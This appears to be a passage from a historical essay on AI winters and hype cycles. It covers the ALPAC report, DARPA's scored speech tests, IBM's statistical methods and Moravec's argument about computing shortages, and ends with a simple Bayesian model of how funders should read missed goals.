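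Some researchers disliked the term "AI". In a book published in 2021, the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge wrote that many machine-learning experts would be surprised, and possibly irritated, to hear their work called AI. To them, he explained, AI was a "long list of failed ideas". According to Communications of the ACM, this description was already out of date when the book appeared. It is also only Wooldridge's impression of his colleagues, so we can't tell from it how many of them avoided the term or when they started.

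Not everyone avoided the term "AI". In 2006 the *New York Times* described a search engine called Accoona as using "a heavy dose of artificial intelligence" to find results that Google might miss. IBM also presented Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as AI.

By the early 2020s, people who worked on neural networks were calling their own field AI. A column in Communications of the ACM attributes this to films and novels, which had made "artificial intelligence" familiar, while "large language model" sounded technical. The column also argues that the old name made predictions of superhuman machines seem more plausible. The name may have had that effect, but the systems had also become far more capable, which would have raised expectations under any name.

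### Company promises and the hype cycle

Recent promises are easier to check than old forecasts, because companies often name a year. 虎嗅网's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (December 2026), a Chinese study, covers 914 AI companies and 239 public promises and predictions with a target year, made by researchers, business people and governments. The compilers, writing as Dongcha Beating, found the companies in industry rankings, stock-exchange listings, databases of failed start-ups and research reports. The oldest prediction dates from 1958, when Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years, but it took 39.

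The compilers report that people kept about 10% of these promises on time, but that figure leaves out 115 of the 239 promises, which were presumably not yet due. Of the other 124, the compilers list 13 as kept on time, 5 as kept late, 17 as partly kept and 89 as still unkept. The 13 kept on time are about 10% of the 124 but only 5% of all 239.

The sample also isn't typical of the industry, because Elon Musk alone made 78 of the 239 promises, mostly about self-driving cars and robots. The totals combine statements from seven decades, so they can't show whether companies became more careful after a slump. They might not have, because, as the compilers suggest, an optimistic timetable helps a company raise money long before its technology is ready.

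They also argue that investors rarely abandon AI, moving from one theme to another instead. To test this, they added up the funding rounds in their database by theme and year, in 2025 dollars. In 14 of 84 year-on-year comparisons, a theme lost more than half its funding. Funding for business software and office automation fell 86% after 2021. But global private investment in AI, as measured by the AI Index, fell only 28% between 2021 and 2023, and by 2025 it was 2.4 times its 2021 level. The database's compilers count only one true winter, in the late 1980s, when the field lost money and people at the same time.

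The totals show that AI as a whole kept its funding, but they don't track individual investors. According to the compilers, the largest investments from 2025 came from sovereign wealth funds, cloud companies and chip makers. Much of the money now in AI models may therefore never have been invested in office automation. The investment comparison also starts in 2013, so it doesn't cover an AI winter.

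The "hype cycle", a curve that the technology research firm Gartner has published since 1995, is a popular account of such swings. When a new technology attracts attention, expectations rise to a peak and then drop into a "trough of disillusionment". They recover more slowly as users learn what the technology is good for, then level off. Self-driving cars have followed this curve fairly well so far. In the Chinese database, funding for self-driving fell from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023, then reached $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026.

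Other technologies don't fit AI's pattern of bust and recovery. Relational databases had no comparable bust, and Lisp machines never recovered from theirs. Communications of the ACM describes a long tradition of computing fashions that disappointed people and then faded, with blockchain among the latest.

Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, report on about 200 booms in technologies that needed a large physical build-out, such as nuclear power. Three in four ended in a bust, and in those busts share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. Share prices are only a rough measure of what people expect a technology to do.

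The hype cycle has no fixed timescale, so it is easy to fit to almost any history afterwards. AI's low point came in 1995 in the *New York Times*, around 1999 at conferences, and no earlier than 2010 in books. An AI researcher who trusted the hype cycle in 1990 would have expected a recovery, but could not have known whether it would take five years or twenty.

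## How research methods and priorities changed

Between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s, many AI researchers stopped writing rules by hand and started fitting statistical models to data. The second winter happened at about the same time, but it does not fully explain the change. Most of the new methods already existed when the expert-systems market collapsed, and the scored tests that helped some of them spread came out of an earlier slump in language and speech research.

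### John Pierce's case against language research

That slump began with John Pierce, the Bell Labs research director who had clashed with McCarthy over computing in 1961. In 1964 he became chairman of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a National Academy of Sciences committee on machine translation. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had been paying for translation projects for about ten years and wanted advice.

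ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reported that nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine without human help, and that there was no immediate prospect of it. In one study, people who read raw machine translations of Russian physics papers were 21% slower and scored 29% lower on comprehension than people who read human translations. Editing could improve the output, but it used up the savings. The Air Force spent $36 per 1,000 Russian words on edited machine translation, while contract translation cost $33. Human translators weren't scarce, as the US Employment Service had about 500 on its books and no requests for a full-time one.

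In a statement printed with the report, Pierce recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, at four or five centres. The government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related subjects over ten years, or about $2 million a year. He was therefore asking for more per year than the projects he criticised had received. He wrote the statement because the report's reviewers feared that agencies would otherwise cut all research on language.

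Hutchins (1996) writes that the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years and made an interest in the subject "almost shameful". A few projects survived. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, listed those at the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA, and the translation company Pangeanic adds one at Wayne State University.

In 1969 Pierce attacked speech recognition too, in a letter to an acoustics journal. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research based on archives and 45 interviews, quotes him comparing the attraction of speech recognition to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". *Whither Speech Recognition?* (古井, 2015) summarises, in Japanese, his scientific argument that people hear only part of what others say and guess the rest. On a noisy train, a native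 English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner can't. Pierce concluded that a machine would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research and resumed it only some years later, when a researcher arrived from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, blames Pierce's two attacks for a funding winter in speech and language that lasted until the mid-1980s. This explanation fits translation better than speech, because ARPA's speech programme ran from 1971 to 1976 and the long gap in speech funding began only after it ended.

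### How DARPA's scored tests worked

Before the mid-1980s, DARPA's managers often had little evidence for judging AI research. Koch and Peterson cite a passage in Roland and Shiman's history that lists a speaker's "body language, perspiration, and nervousness" among the managers' clues. The researchers kept a code of silence about the weak points in one another's work.

In the 1970s, the demand for military relevance sometimes changed how researchers wrote proposals more than what they studied. Edward Feigenbaum recalled that he and his colleagues at Stanford knew almost nothing about the armed forces. When their attempts to describe military uses looked silly, DARPA staff wrote the justifications themselves and attached them to the proposals.

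In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed judging speech research by competition. Charles Wayne, who had come from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest in 1987. This approach became known as the common task method, in which research groups use the same dataset and compete for the best published score.

The early contests used a database called Resource Management, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, which Pallett (1989), in *Benchmark tests for DARPA resource management database performance evaluations*, describes. Test documents held by the Linguistic Data Consortium, or LDC, show the procedure:

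1. DARPA set the task. A program had to turn continuous speech into written words.
2. The groups trained their programs on common recordings. For programs that adapted to a particular speaker, the database had 600 sentences from each of 12 people, 7,200 in all.
3. The organisers set aside other recordings for testing. In a trial run before a meeting in March 1987, the contractor BBN tested its system on 100 sentences, 25 from each of four speakers.
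4. Each group produced its transcripts in a standard format, and the organisers compared them with the correct words under common scoring rules.
5. The groups reported their scores and methods at a meeting, and DARPA repeated the exercise.

The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose a speaker says "list all ships in the gulf" and the program writes "list ships in the golf". It has missed one word and got another wrong, so its error rate is 2/6, or 33%.

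According to Koch and Peterson, BBN's statistical system narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon in 1987. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach won decisively. In Koch and Peterson's view, these results settled an argument that years of debate had not. The LDC describes the early tests as giving groups considerable freedom to choose how much training material and which grammar to use. Either choice could affect a score, so the 1987 result deserves some caution.

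Some researchers disliked the tests. One told Mark Liberman, a former head of linguistics at Bell Labs, that taking them was "like being in first grade again". But Church thinks no other kind of language programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America, because the scores protected sponsors against "glamour and deceit". Liberman counts it as a further benefit that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, and that some groups took part without any DARPA money.

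In a 2020 article looking back on the work, Liberman and Wayne attributed major advances in language technology to the common task method, several years of strong funding, larger datasets and faster computers, according to AAAI's summary. Wayne was assessing his own programme, yet he gave a lot of credit to other factors.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* traces scored tests to the late 1950s and describes them as dormant in the 1970s. They spread quickly in the late 1980s. Grishman's *Whither Written Language Evaluation?* describes a series of contests, starting in 1987, in which programs read texts and filled in forms about the events in them. Machine learning researchers had held their own workshops since 1981, and according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a graduate student named David Aha gave them a common set of problems by putting datasets online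 for anyone to download.

Sears made his proposal in 1985, and researchers were planning the tests at a DARPA meeting in autumn 1986, while federal spending on AI was still rising. These dates don't fit very well with Koch and Peterson's argument that the collapse of symbolic AI gave DARPA a "hard reset" and let it impose this system. Church's explanation is better because it starts from the earlier shortage of money among speech and language researchers. The later bust may have made other AI researchers more willing to accept scored tests, but it can't explain why DARPA started them.

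### Counting words at IBM

The statistical approach to speech came from outside the AI laboratories. According to Communications of the ACM, IBM took up speech recognition in the 1970s because it wanted new uses for its mainframes, which faced competition from smaller computers. Its group, under Fred Jelinek, used a hidden Markov model, which treats the spoken words as hidden and the sounds as evidence about them. The program looks for the sequence of words with the highest combined probability, based on how likely the words are to follow one another and how likely they are to produce those sounds.

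Suppose someone says "over there". The recording is noisy, and the sound fits "their" twice as well as "there". But in the training text, "there" follows "over" nine times as often as "their" does. The program multiplies the two ratios and gets odds of nine to two for "there", so it chooses the right word without anyone having to write a rule of grammar.

Most AI researchers thought that counting words in text couldn't work for language in general. Anthony Oettinger, a member of Pierce's committee, supplied a favourite example by comparing "Time flies like an arrow" with "Fruit flies like a banana". A program seemed to need the knowledge that fruit flies exist and time flies don't to parse both sentences correctly. Pierce had argued much the same about speech. He was right that listeners guess, but IBM showed that a program could make useful guesses by counting words in a large enough body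 of text.

Finding enough text was hard before the web. IBM's best source was about 100 million words of legal documents that it had typed into computers while defending itself against an antitrust case. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although each sentence took a mainframe all night to process. In the late 1980s the company applied similar methods to translation, a problem that ALPAC had advised the government not to expect machines to solve soon.

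Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s. John Makhoul of BBN told Koch and Peterson that linguists used to dismiss them as "dumb engineering". By about 1992, statistical parsing methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream research. At the end of the 1990s, people could buy a program that transcribed continuous speech on a home computer.

The second winter had little to do with the early work, because IBM paid for much of it and had a working system before the expert-systems market collapsed. The first supposed winter doesn't explain the work either, since IBM was trying to sell computers.

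### Pearl's networks, Brooks's robots and narrower problems

Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, also brought probability to the centre of AI. He was already known in symbolic AI as an expert on search. By the mid-1980s he was developing Bayesian networks, diagrams that link causes to effects and attach a probability to each link.

A small example shows what they added. Suppose a warning light comes on whenever a pump fails or the power surges, and at no other time. On any day there is a 1% chance that the pump fails and a separate 4% chance of a surge. The light therefore comes on about 5% of the time, and an engineer who sees it should put the chance of a failed pump at about 20%. If she then learns there was a surge, the chance drops back to 1%, because the surge already explains the light.

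An expert system with the rule "if the light is on, suspect the pump" would need extra rules to withdraw that conclusion. Some expert systems attached a degree of confidence to their answers, but they calculated it by arbitrary rules, according to Communications of the ACM. Pearl's networks followed the laws of probability and could still produce explanations that a person could check.

Other AI researchers adopted Pearl's probabilistic approach during the bust, although he had begun working on it during the boom. He published his main book on it in 1988, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell has said that leading figures from both the logical and neural-network camps adopted a probabilistic approach within a few years. Russell helped by publishing a textbook with Peter Norvig in 1995 that gave special attention to probability and quickly became the standard one.

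Rodney Brooks at MIT objected to a different part of symbolic AI, its reliance on internal models of the world. Earlier robots such as SRI's Shakey used sensor data to build a model of the room, planned their actions in the model and then tried to carry them out. Brooks pointed out that insects move fluently with tiny brains, and he wanted robots to respond directly to their surroundings. He published a design for this in 1986, again before the bust. By the early 2000s, a company he founded with his students had sold millions of robotic vacuum cleaners.

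Other ideas were popular for a shorter time. In case-based reasoning, a program looks up a similar past problem and adapts its solution. This seemed a promising way to avoid the work of writing rules, and Senator recalls that it dominated the AAAI conference in 1990. But many applications only retrieved the old case and skipped the difficult step of adapting it. Artificial life, which studied simulated organisms that copied themselves and competed for computer time, attracted much interest in the early 1990s and then faded as a separate field.

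According to Senator, sponsors in this period also tended to fund specific tasks, such as understanding images, processing language and planning, rather than general approaches to AI. Researchers built systems for detecting fraud, managing telephone networks and operating spacecraft. Hand-written grammars, large general-purpose reasoning programs and expert systems as a research topic fell out of favor. Cyc, a collection of everyday knowledge, has since grown to 30 million rules, but few other projects took the same approach.

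### Neural networks outside the AI departments

Neural networks had been out of favour in AI departments since well before the second winter. Minsky and Papert had proved in *Perceptrons* that networks with one layer of weights could not solve some very simple problems. Suppose a network should output yes when exactly one of two lights is on. It adds up the weights of the lights that are on and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold, *t*. When both lights are off, the total is zero and the output must be no, so *t* can't be negative. Each weight must be greater than *t* for the network to output yes when only that light is on. But then the two weights together also exceed *t*, so the network wrongly outputs yes when both lights are on.

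A second layer solves this. One unit can detect that at least one light is on and another that both are, and the output can subtract the second signal from the first. Such a network was still hard to train, because it wasn't obvious which inner weights had caused a mistake. Backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams publicised in 1986, works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each weight contributed, then adjusts the weights accordingly.

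The proof in *Perceptrons* did not have to end research on neural networks. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued in 1996 that people took it as the end of the field largely because symbolic AI was establishing itself as the legitimate approach, with its own leaders and control over resources. Textbooks support his account. According to *Communications of the ACM*, Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences, on the grounds that programs that started from a random network had never succeeded.

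Neural-network research continued in places where AI's leaders had little say. Rumelhart was a psychologist. Hinton had trained in psychology and in AI at Edinburgh. He soon left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' involvement in "Star Wars". Manchester University's specialists came from electrical engineering and physics. From the mid-1980s Bell Labs trained networks to read handwritten digits supplied by the US Postal Service, and in 1996 the manufacturer NCR built the technology into its cheque-reading machines.

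Neural networks had their own slumps and recoveries. Interest in them dropped around 1970, when AI as a whole was growing, and revived in 1986, at the peak of the expert-systems boom. It dropped again in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Koch and Peterson attribute this second drop mainly to how hard the networks were to train. Training was not guaranteed to find the best solution, and researchers often needed several attempts and a lot of adjustment. Meanwhile, rival methods such as support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two groups of examples, performed well and came with mathematical guarantees.

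Neural network research probably survived because its supporters had several unrelated sources of money and jobs. A psychology department, a telephone company and a Canadian university were unlikely to all lose interest at once, and none of them depended much on the reputation of expert systems.

### Whether the winter made AI more varied

In Communications of the ACM, Haigh argues that AI became more pluralistic after the bust because "loss of faith in formerly dominant approaches created space for new ideas". The dates below partly support this, since the new approaches appeared before the bust but mostly spread during or after it.

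| Approach | Already under way | Wider adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical speech recognition | 1970s, at IBM | DARPA's contests, 1987–88 |
| Scored tests for speech | 1985–86, at DARPA | Vision and other areas in the 1990s |
| Bayesian networks | Mid-1980s, at UCLA | Standard textbook in 1995 |
| Robots without a central plan | 1986, at MIT | Mass-market products by the early 2000s |
| Multi-layer neural networks | 1986, mainly outside AI departments | Some AI courses in the mid-1990s, most of the field after 2012 |

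Statistical work on speech and translation would almost certainly have spread without a winter. It had a rich corporate sponsor and produced good results. Processors and storage were also getting cheaper, so by the early 1990s other groups could run programs that had once needed a mainframe.

It is harder to tell whether the winter sped up the adoption of Bayesian networks. Expert systems were out of fashion, so students and lecturers had good reason to look elsewhere, and this may have brought Pearl's ideas into AI courses sooner. But those ideas might have spread just as fast without the winter, because they solved a problem that rules handled badly. South Korea could be a useful comparison, since AI funding there kept rising. If Korean researchers adopted probabilistic methods as quickly as Americans did, the winter can't have mattered much, but Haigh doesn't say which methods they used.

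Technical problems with expert systems also led researchers to look for alternatives to hand-written rules while sponsors were still generous. According to Senator, the AAAI conference first had a category for "knowledge acquisition", the work of getting rules out of experts, in 1986. A year later, the organisers grouped it with machine learning. He thinks this may show that people already saw the need for programs that could learn some of their own knowledge.

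It is also uncertain how much more varied AI became. The best count, by Koch and Peterson, covers 90,000 papers from 14 conferences between 1993 and 2018, so it starts after the bust and can't show how varied research was before. Several of the conferences deal with language, vision or web search, and much of that work had been going on for decades under other names. Some of the new variety therefore came from a broader definition of AI.

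Earlier history also shows that AI research can be varied without a winter. In the 1950s and 1960s, while funding was coming in, researchers worked on logic, neural networks, models of human thought and checkers programs that learned. Another explanation for the variety of the 1990s and 2000s, from Koch and Peterson, is that data and computing power were still limited. Several methods therefore reached similar accuracy, and no group had a strong reason to abandon its own.

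The evidence supports, at most, the claim that a bust can help people who already have a working alternative. Pearl, Hinton and the IBM group had spent years developing theirs with other sources of support. If the bust had cut off those sources too, AI researchers would have had fewer methods to choose from.

### Lost work and narrower tests

Historians know much more about the methods that succeeded than about projects that ended early, so they probably underestimate the losses. Machine translation in the United States lost about two decades of serious public funding. Pierce had wanted the underlying science to continue with $2.5 million a year, and nobody knows what researchers would have found with that money.

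Accounts of the second winter differ on what happened to jobs. Koch and Peterson write that academic positions, once plentiful, disappeared and researchers "fled to industry". Haigh has seen no evidence that established AI professors left for other parts of computer science in large numbers, but he says that the shortage of grants reduced opportunities for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Both accounts could be right if the job losses and reduced opportunities mainly affected people without permanent posts. Neither account includes a count, and people who never started a career in AI are especially hard to find.

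The scored tests also had drawbacks. Sparck Jones (2001), in *Automatic language and information processing*, cautioned that DARPA's laboratory evaluations rested on very strong assumptions. Another problem is that a single score leaves out other differences between methods, such as how much data each one needs. In the early days of machine learning, papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples. A reader could see, for example, that one method reached 90% with 1,000 examples while another needed 100,000 to reach 92%. A table that lists only the best accuracy ranks the second method higher and omits that it needed 100 times as many examples.

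Koch and Peterson argue that once top conferences expected record scores, the safest choice for researchers was to make small improvements to whatever method was already winning. After a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, research on neural networks grew quickly, and AI became what they call a "monoculture". *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) repeats their finding that other approaches "rapidly faded away".

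That wording is stronger than the data support. In Koch and Peterson's own figures, the number of papers on other methods stayed roughly level after 2013 while the field grew, so those methods lost most of their share of attention.

Scored contests can't be the whole cause of the narrowing either, because they coexisted with a wide range of methods for about 25 years. Koch and Peterson accept this and attribute much of the narrowing to graphics chips, very large datasets and technology companies with the money to use both. Neural networks kept improving as researchers made them larger, while rival methods benefited much less. The contest scores made that difference visible and gave researchers a reason to favor neural networks.

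Church has also become more worried about the method he praised in 2017. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, argue that the pursuit of record scores displaces work with other disciplines. They warn that it could lead to claims of superhuman performance, unrealistic expectations and another AI winter.

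## Whether past winters were partly shortages of computing power

AI researchers of the 1970s and 1980s worked on very slow computers. Some of the ideas that sponsors gave up on may have been sound but needed more powerful machines. If so, the winters had more in common with a hardware shortage than is suggested by the usual account, which attributes both winters to the limited capabilities of AI systems.

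### The American computer that British researchers wanted

When Lighthill began his review, Edinburgh was pressing the SRC for a PDP-10, the DEC computer that most American AI researchers used. Sussex wanted American hardware too, according to Bushell. In a reply printed in Lighthill and colleagues, Sutherland, of Sussex, wrote that no British group was likely to get far without access to a PDP-10. Michie, in another reply, called the machine essential and admitted that needing an American import was embarrassing.

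Neither man gave a price, and the volume records no decision by the SRC. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who programmed a PDP-10 in the early 1970s, remembers the AI computers of that decade as million-dollar machines.

The PDP-10's main attraction was the existing American software it could run, rather than its speed. Sutherland argued that visiting Americans would need to run their existing programs, and that a British student coming home from MIT would otherwise have to leave his work behind. Michie liked the machine's design but cared more about the stock of American AI software that ran on it. In the longer term, he wanted British computers to run the same software, with a full development project under way by about 1977.

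The British groups lacked a compatible machine because nobody had agreed to pay for one. Buying one would have helped them catch up with MIT and Stanford, but it would not have addressed Lighthill's main complaint, because the American laboratories already had PDP-10s and he found disenchantment in reports on robot work everywhere.

### Moravec's thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec thought that the Americans were badly short of computing power as well. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to individual AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS, or one million instructions per second. His evidence is a list of the machines that AI laboratories typically used:

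| Period | Typical machine | Rough price | Speed in MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | As much as a 1998 supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 |
| 1960s | DEC PDP-1 and PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 |
| 1970s | DEC PDP-10 | About $1 million | Just under 1 |
| Early 1980s | DEC VAX | $100,000 | 1 |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 |
| 1990 | Cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 |

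The power then rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

AI laboratories in effect used falling prices to buy cheaper computers instead of faster ones. The first few centres had the largest machines of their day. After the early programs disappointed, sponsors paid only for medium-sized ones, and when military-related funding fell at the end of the Vietnam War, laboratories made do with ageing equipment. Funding improved in the early 1980s, but more groups shared it. Moravec (1998) concludes that spreading the money this way used up the whole gain in efficiency (*The big freeze*, the caption to his chart of these machines). By 1990 the price of one PDP-10 would have bought about a thousand computers of the same speed.

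Moravec also blamed habit. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that his adviser, John McCarthy, wrote in many essays that existing computers were good enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

The list is one man's account of the machines he knew, and it doesn't quite agree with the rest of his article, which says that widely available computers had reached 10 MIPS by the end of the 1980s. The flat stretch therefore probably ended a little before 1990 in the better-equipped laboratories. But even a tenfold error would be small compared with a hundred-thousandfold gap.

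The best later dataset is harder to reconcile with Moravec's view that the general growth in computer power had not reached AI. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated how many arithmetic operations it took to train 19 milestone learning systems published between 1952 and 2010. The number doubled about every 21 months, a roughly 120,000-fold increase over thirty years, which is close to the growth in computer power generally. An earlier count by OpenAI, which added ten papers from before 2012, gave a doubling time of about two years.

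However, these studies measured the size of training runs, which depends on how long the computer runs as well as how fast it is. A 1-MIPS machine carries out 60 million instructions in a minute and about 600 billion in a week. A researcher with a personal workstation could leave it running for a week, while earlier researchers might have had a few minutes on a shared machine. Training runs could therefore have grown 10,000-fold without any increase in computer speed.

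The sample also has a gap, because the paper's references include no learning system from between about 1960 and 1980. A line fitted through the data therefore can't show whether growth stalled in those years. Symbolic programs, which made up most of AI at the time, had no training runs to count. The dataset makes it unlikely that the computing power used by the best-known learning programs stayed flat for thirty years. But Moravec's claim remains plausible for ordinary AI work in the 1960s and 1970s, for which his list of machines is still the better evidence.

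### Whether the speed of the typical machine mattered

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked which computers were supposed to have limited progress in AI. If progress depended on the typical researcher's machine, he wrote, sponsors could have sped it up by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depended on the fastest machine anyone in AI had, Moravec needed to show how fast that machine was. Hanson thought some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, which were large parallel computers, before 1990.

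Moravec replied that a handful of AI laboratories did have them but hardly used them. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot-mapping program on one with 4,096 processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, no better than two of the workstations on his desk.

Giving all the equipment to 1% of the sites would have made each of them a hundred times better equipped, which Moravec valued at about a seven-year head start. But he expected the political fallout to cost the field 90% of its funding, and he doubted that so few people could get through all the necessary trial and error. So even in Moravec's view, AI needed more than computing power, though he thought computing power set the pace.

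### Why faster machines add so little to a search

Lighthill's argument about theorem proving counts against blaming slow computers. He wrote that the combinatorial explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

With ten choices at every step, a program that has time to examine a million plans can look six steps ahead. On a computer a thousand times faster, it can examine a billion plans and look nine steps ahead. In general, making a computer *s* times faster adds log *s* / log *b* steps, where *b* is the number of choices at each step. With ten choices, the hundred-thousandfold growth in computer speed from 1960 to 1990 would have added five steps.

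The arithmetic is right, but it understates how useful faster hardware was. If a good rule of thumb cuts the ten choices to two, the same thousandfold gain adds ten steps instead of three, so better rules and faster machines each increase the benefit of the other. A few extra steps can also matter a lot.

Chess programs are the best evidence that past winters were partly shortages of computing power, because computer companies wanted the publicity and lent their fastest machines to run them. According to Moravec, the number of move sequences the programs could explore rose about ten-million-fold in forty years. With ten choices a turn, that increase would let a program look only seven turns further ahead. Yet in that time the programs went from atrocious play to beating the world champion. In 1997, Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and looked fourteen turns ahead on average.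 Moravec also credits a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and better scoring of positions, so speed was not the only cause of the improvement.

Theorem proving itself eventually gave a similar result. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. At 1 MIPS, the same run would have taken nearly five years.

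### Why learning from data is different

Lighthill's argument applies much less to programs that learn. A neural network with 1,000 weights that can each take ten values has 10^1,000 possible settings, more than any computer could ever try. Training doesn't have to try them all, because in each round backpropagation calculates which way to move every weight, and the program moves them all slightly.

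The work therefore grows in proportion to the number of weights multiplied by the number of examples. With 1,000 weights, 1,000 examples, 100 passes through the examples and about six operations per weight for each example, training takes 600 million operations, or ten minutes at a million operations a second. In the same ten minutes, a computer a thousand times faster could train a network with 100 times as many weights on ten times as many examples. The larger network won't be a thousand times more accurate, and somebody has to find the extra examples. But the speedup allows a much bigger model and much more data, whereas it would have extended a search by only three steps.

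Lighthill applied his argument to learning. He thought programs could learn to recognise words from more and more speakers only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. Twenty years later, a Carnegie Mellon program called Sphinx II could recognise several thousand words spoken by arbitrary English speakers. It had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuits, which together had over a hundred times the power of a PDP-10.

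Sphinx II also needed the statistical methods and the recordings, so hardware was not the only reason Lighthill's forecast failed. But those methods were hard to use without a lot of computing power. IBM's 1984 speech system needed a mainframe, and few university laboratories could have spared one.

Slow machines may have led the whole field to favour hand-written programs. Moravec observed that at 1 MIPS the best results in computer vision came from hand-crafted code, while at 100 MIPS programs had so many settings that machine learning adjusted them better than people could. Similarly, the good print-reading programs of the late 1980s relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters, and trainable ones appeared as computers passed 100 MIPS.

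In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker made a related argument, that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software available at the time rather than because it is better than the alternatives. She called this the "hardware lottery". On this view, symbolic AI was partly lucky that it suited the computers of the 1960s and 1970s, and neural networks were later lucky that graphics processors (GPUs), which were built for drawing images, could also do the arithmetic of training quickly.

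Most researchers did not use those chips for several years after they could buy them. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2005 paper that described using them for large-scale machine learning, and another on training neural networks with them in 2006. But they were still uncommon in the field before 2012, according to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. It attributes most of the later growth in training compute to researchers finding ways to use many chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

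### When a shortage looks like failure

A shortage of computing power explains little of the expert-systems bust, because the rules ran well enough on ordinary workstations. It better explains why programs that learned from data were not ready to replace expert systems.

The early 1970s are harder to judge, because researchers can be short of computing power without knowing it. Moravec noticed the shortage when he tried to make a PDP-10 combine pictures from two viewpoints. He later estimated that finding the edges and movements in one picture of a million points takes about 100 million instructions. A 1-MIPS computer needs 100 seconds for that, while the human retina handles about ten such pictures every second.

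In 1974 Moravec guessed that human-level intelligence would take a trillion operations a second, a million times what the PDP-10 could do. He recalls that others in the field thought this horribly pessimistic. He has since raised the figure to 100 trillion. Because his estimate was off by a hundredfold, even he, the researcher who complained most about the shortage, could not have told a sponsor how much computing power to buy.

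Other researchers worked on problems that kept them from noticing a shortage of computing power. Hanson pointed out that many of them had long avoided vision, speech and chess because those problems seemed to need fast computers. They preferred problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew. Such researchers have little reason to ask for better machines, so a sponsor reading their grant applications would see no sign of a shortage.

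Lighthill saw the same slow vision programs as Moravec and drew the opposite conclusion. He called the amount of computer time they needed to tell everyday objects apart "most discouraging" and counted it against the whole effort to build robots. He was more patient about computers that might teach in ordinary language, concluding only that the 1970s were the wrong decade to start because the work required very large computer capacity.

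A program that takes minutes to interpret a picture may be using a bad method or a slow computer, and watching it run doesn't show which. The obvious test is to run it on a much faster computer, but weapons designers and codebreakers had most of the few supercomputers, and AI laboratories could not afford one. A sponsor who took the slowness for failure would cut the budget, leaving the laboratory with its old computer for longer. Official papers would then record a capability-driven winter, whether or not the method would have worked on a better machine.

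## Why the cause of a slowdown should matter: a simple model

When a laboratory misses a goal, its funder has to decide how much to blame the technology. A miss during a known chip shortage should lower the funder's confidence in the technology less than a miss in normal times. A small model shows how much less, and suggests how a capability-driven winter and a supply-driven pause should differ in their effects on prices, wages and research. Its probabilities are all invented.

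### One missed goal

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 0.70 chance that a laboratory's approach works, and the laboratory has promised a result by December. If the approach works, there is still a 0.30 chance of missing the date because projects run late, compared with 0.90 if it doesn't work. The laboratory then misses the date.

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to follow with 1,000 imaginary projects. The approach works in 700 of them, and 210 of those miss the date. It doesn't work in the other 300, and 270 of those miss. That makes 480 misses, of which 210 come from sound approaches, so the funder's belief should fall from 0.70 to 0.44:

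(0.70 × 0.30) / (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 0.21 / 0.48 = 0.44

Now suppose everyone knows the laboratory couldn't get enough chips. A miss is then likely whether the approach works (probability 0.95) or not (0.98). Out of 1,000 projects, 665 sound ones and 294 unsound ones miss the date. After a miss, the funder therefore puts the probability that the approach works at 665 / 959, or 0.69, almost the same as before.

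Often the funder can't be sure the shortage is real. If there is an even chance that it is only an excuse, the probability of a miss is the average of the two cases, 0.625 for a sound approach and 0.94 for an unsound one. The funder's belief that the approach is sound falls to 0.4375 / 0.7195, or 0.61. This is closer to 0.69 than to 0.44 because misses are twice as common when the shortage is real, so a miss is evidence of a shortage. A funder who was 90% sure the laboratory was making excuses would end up at 0.48.

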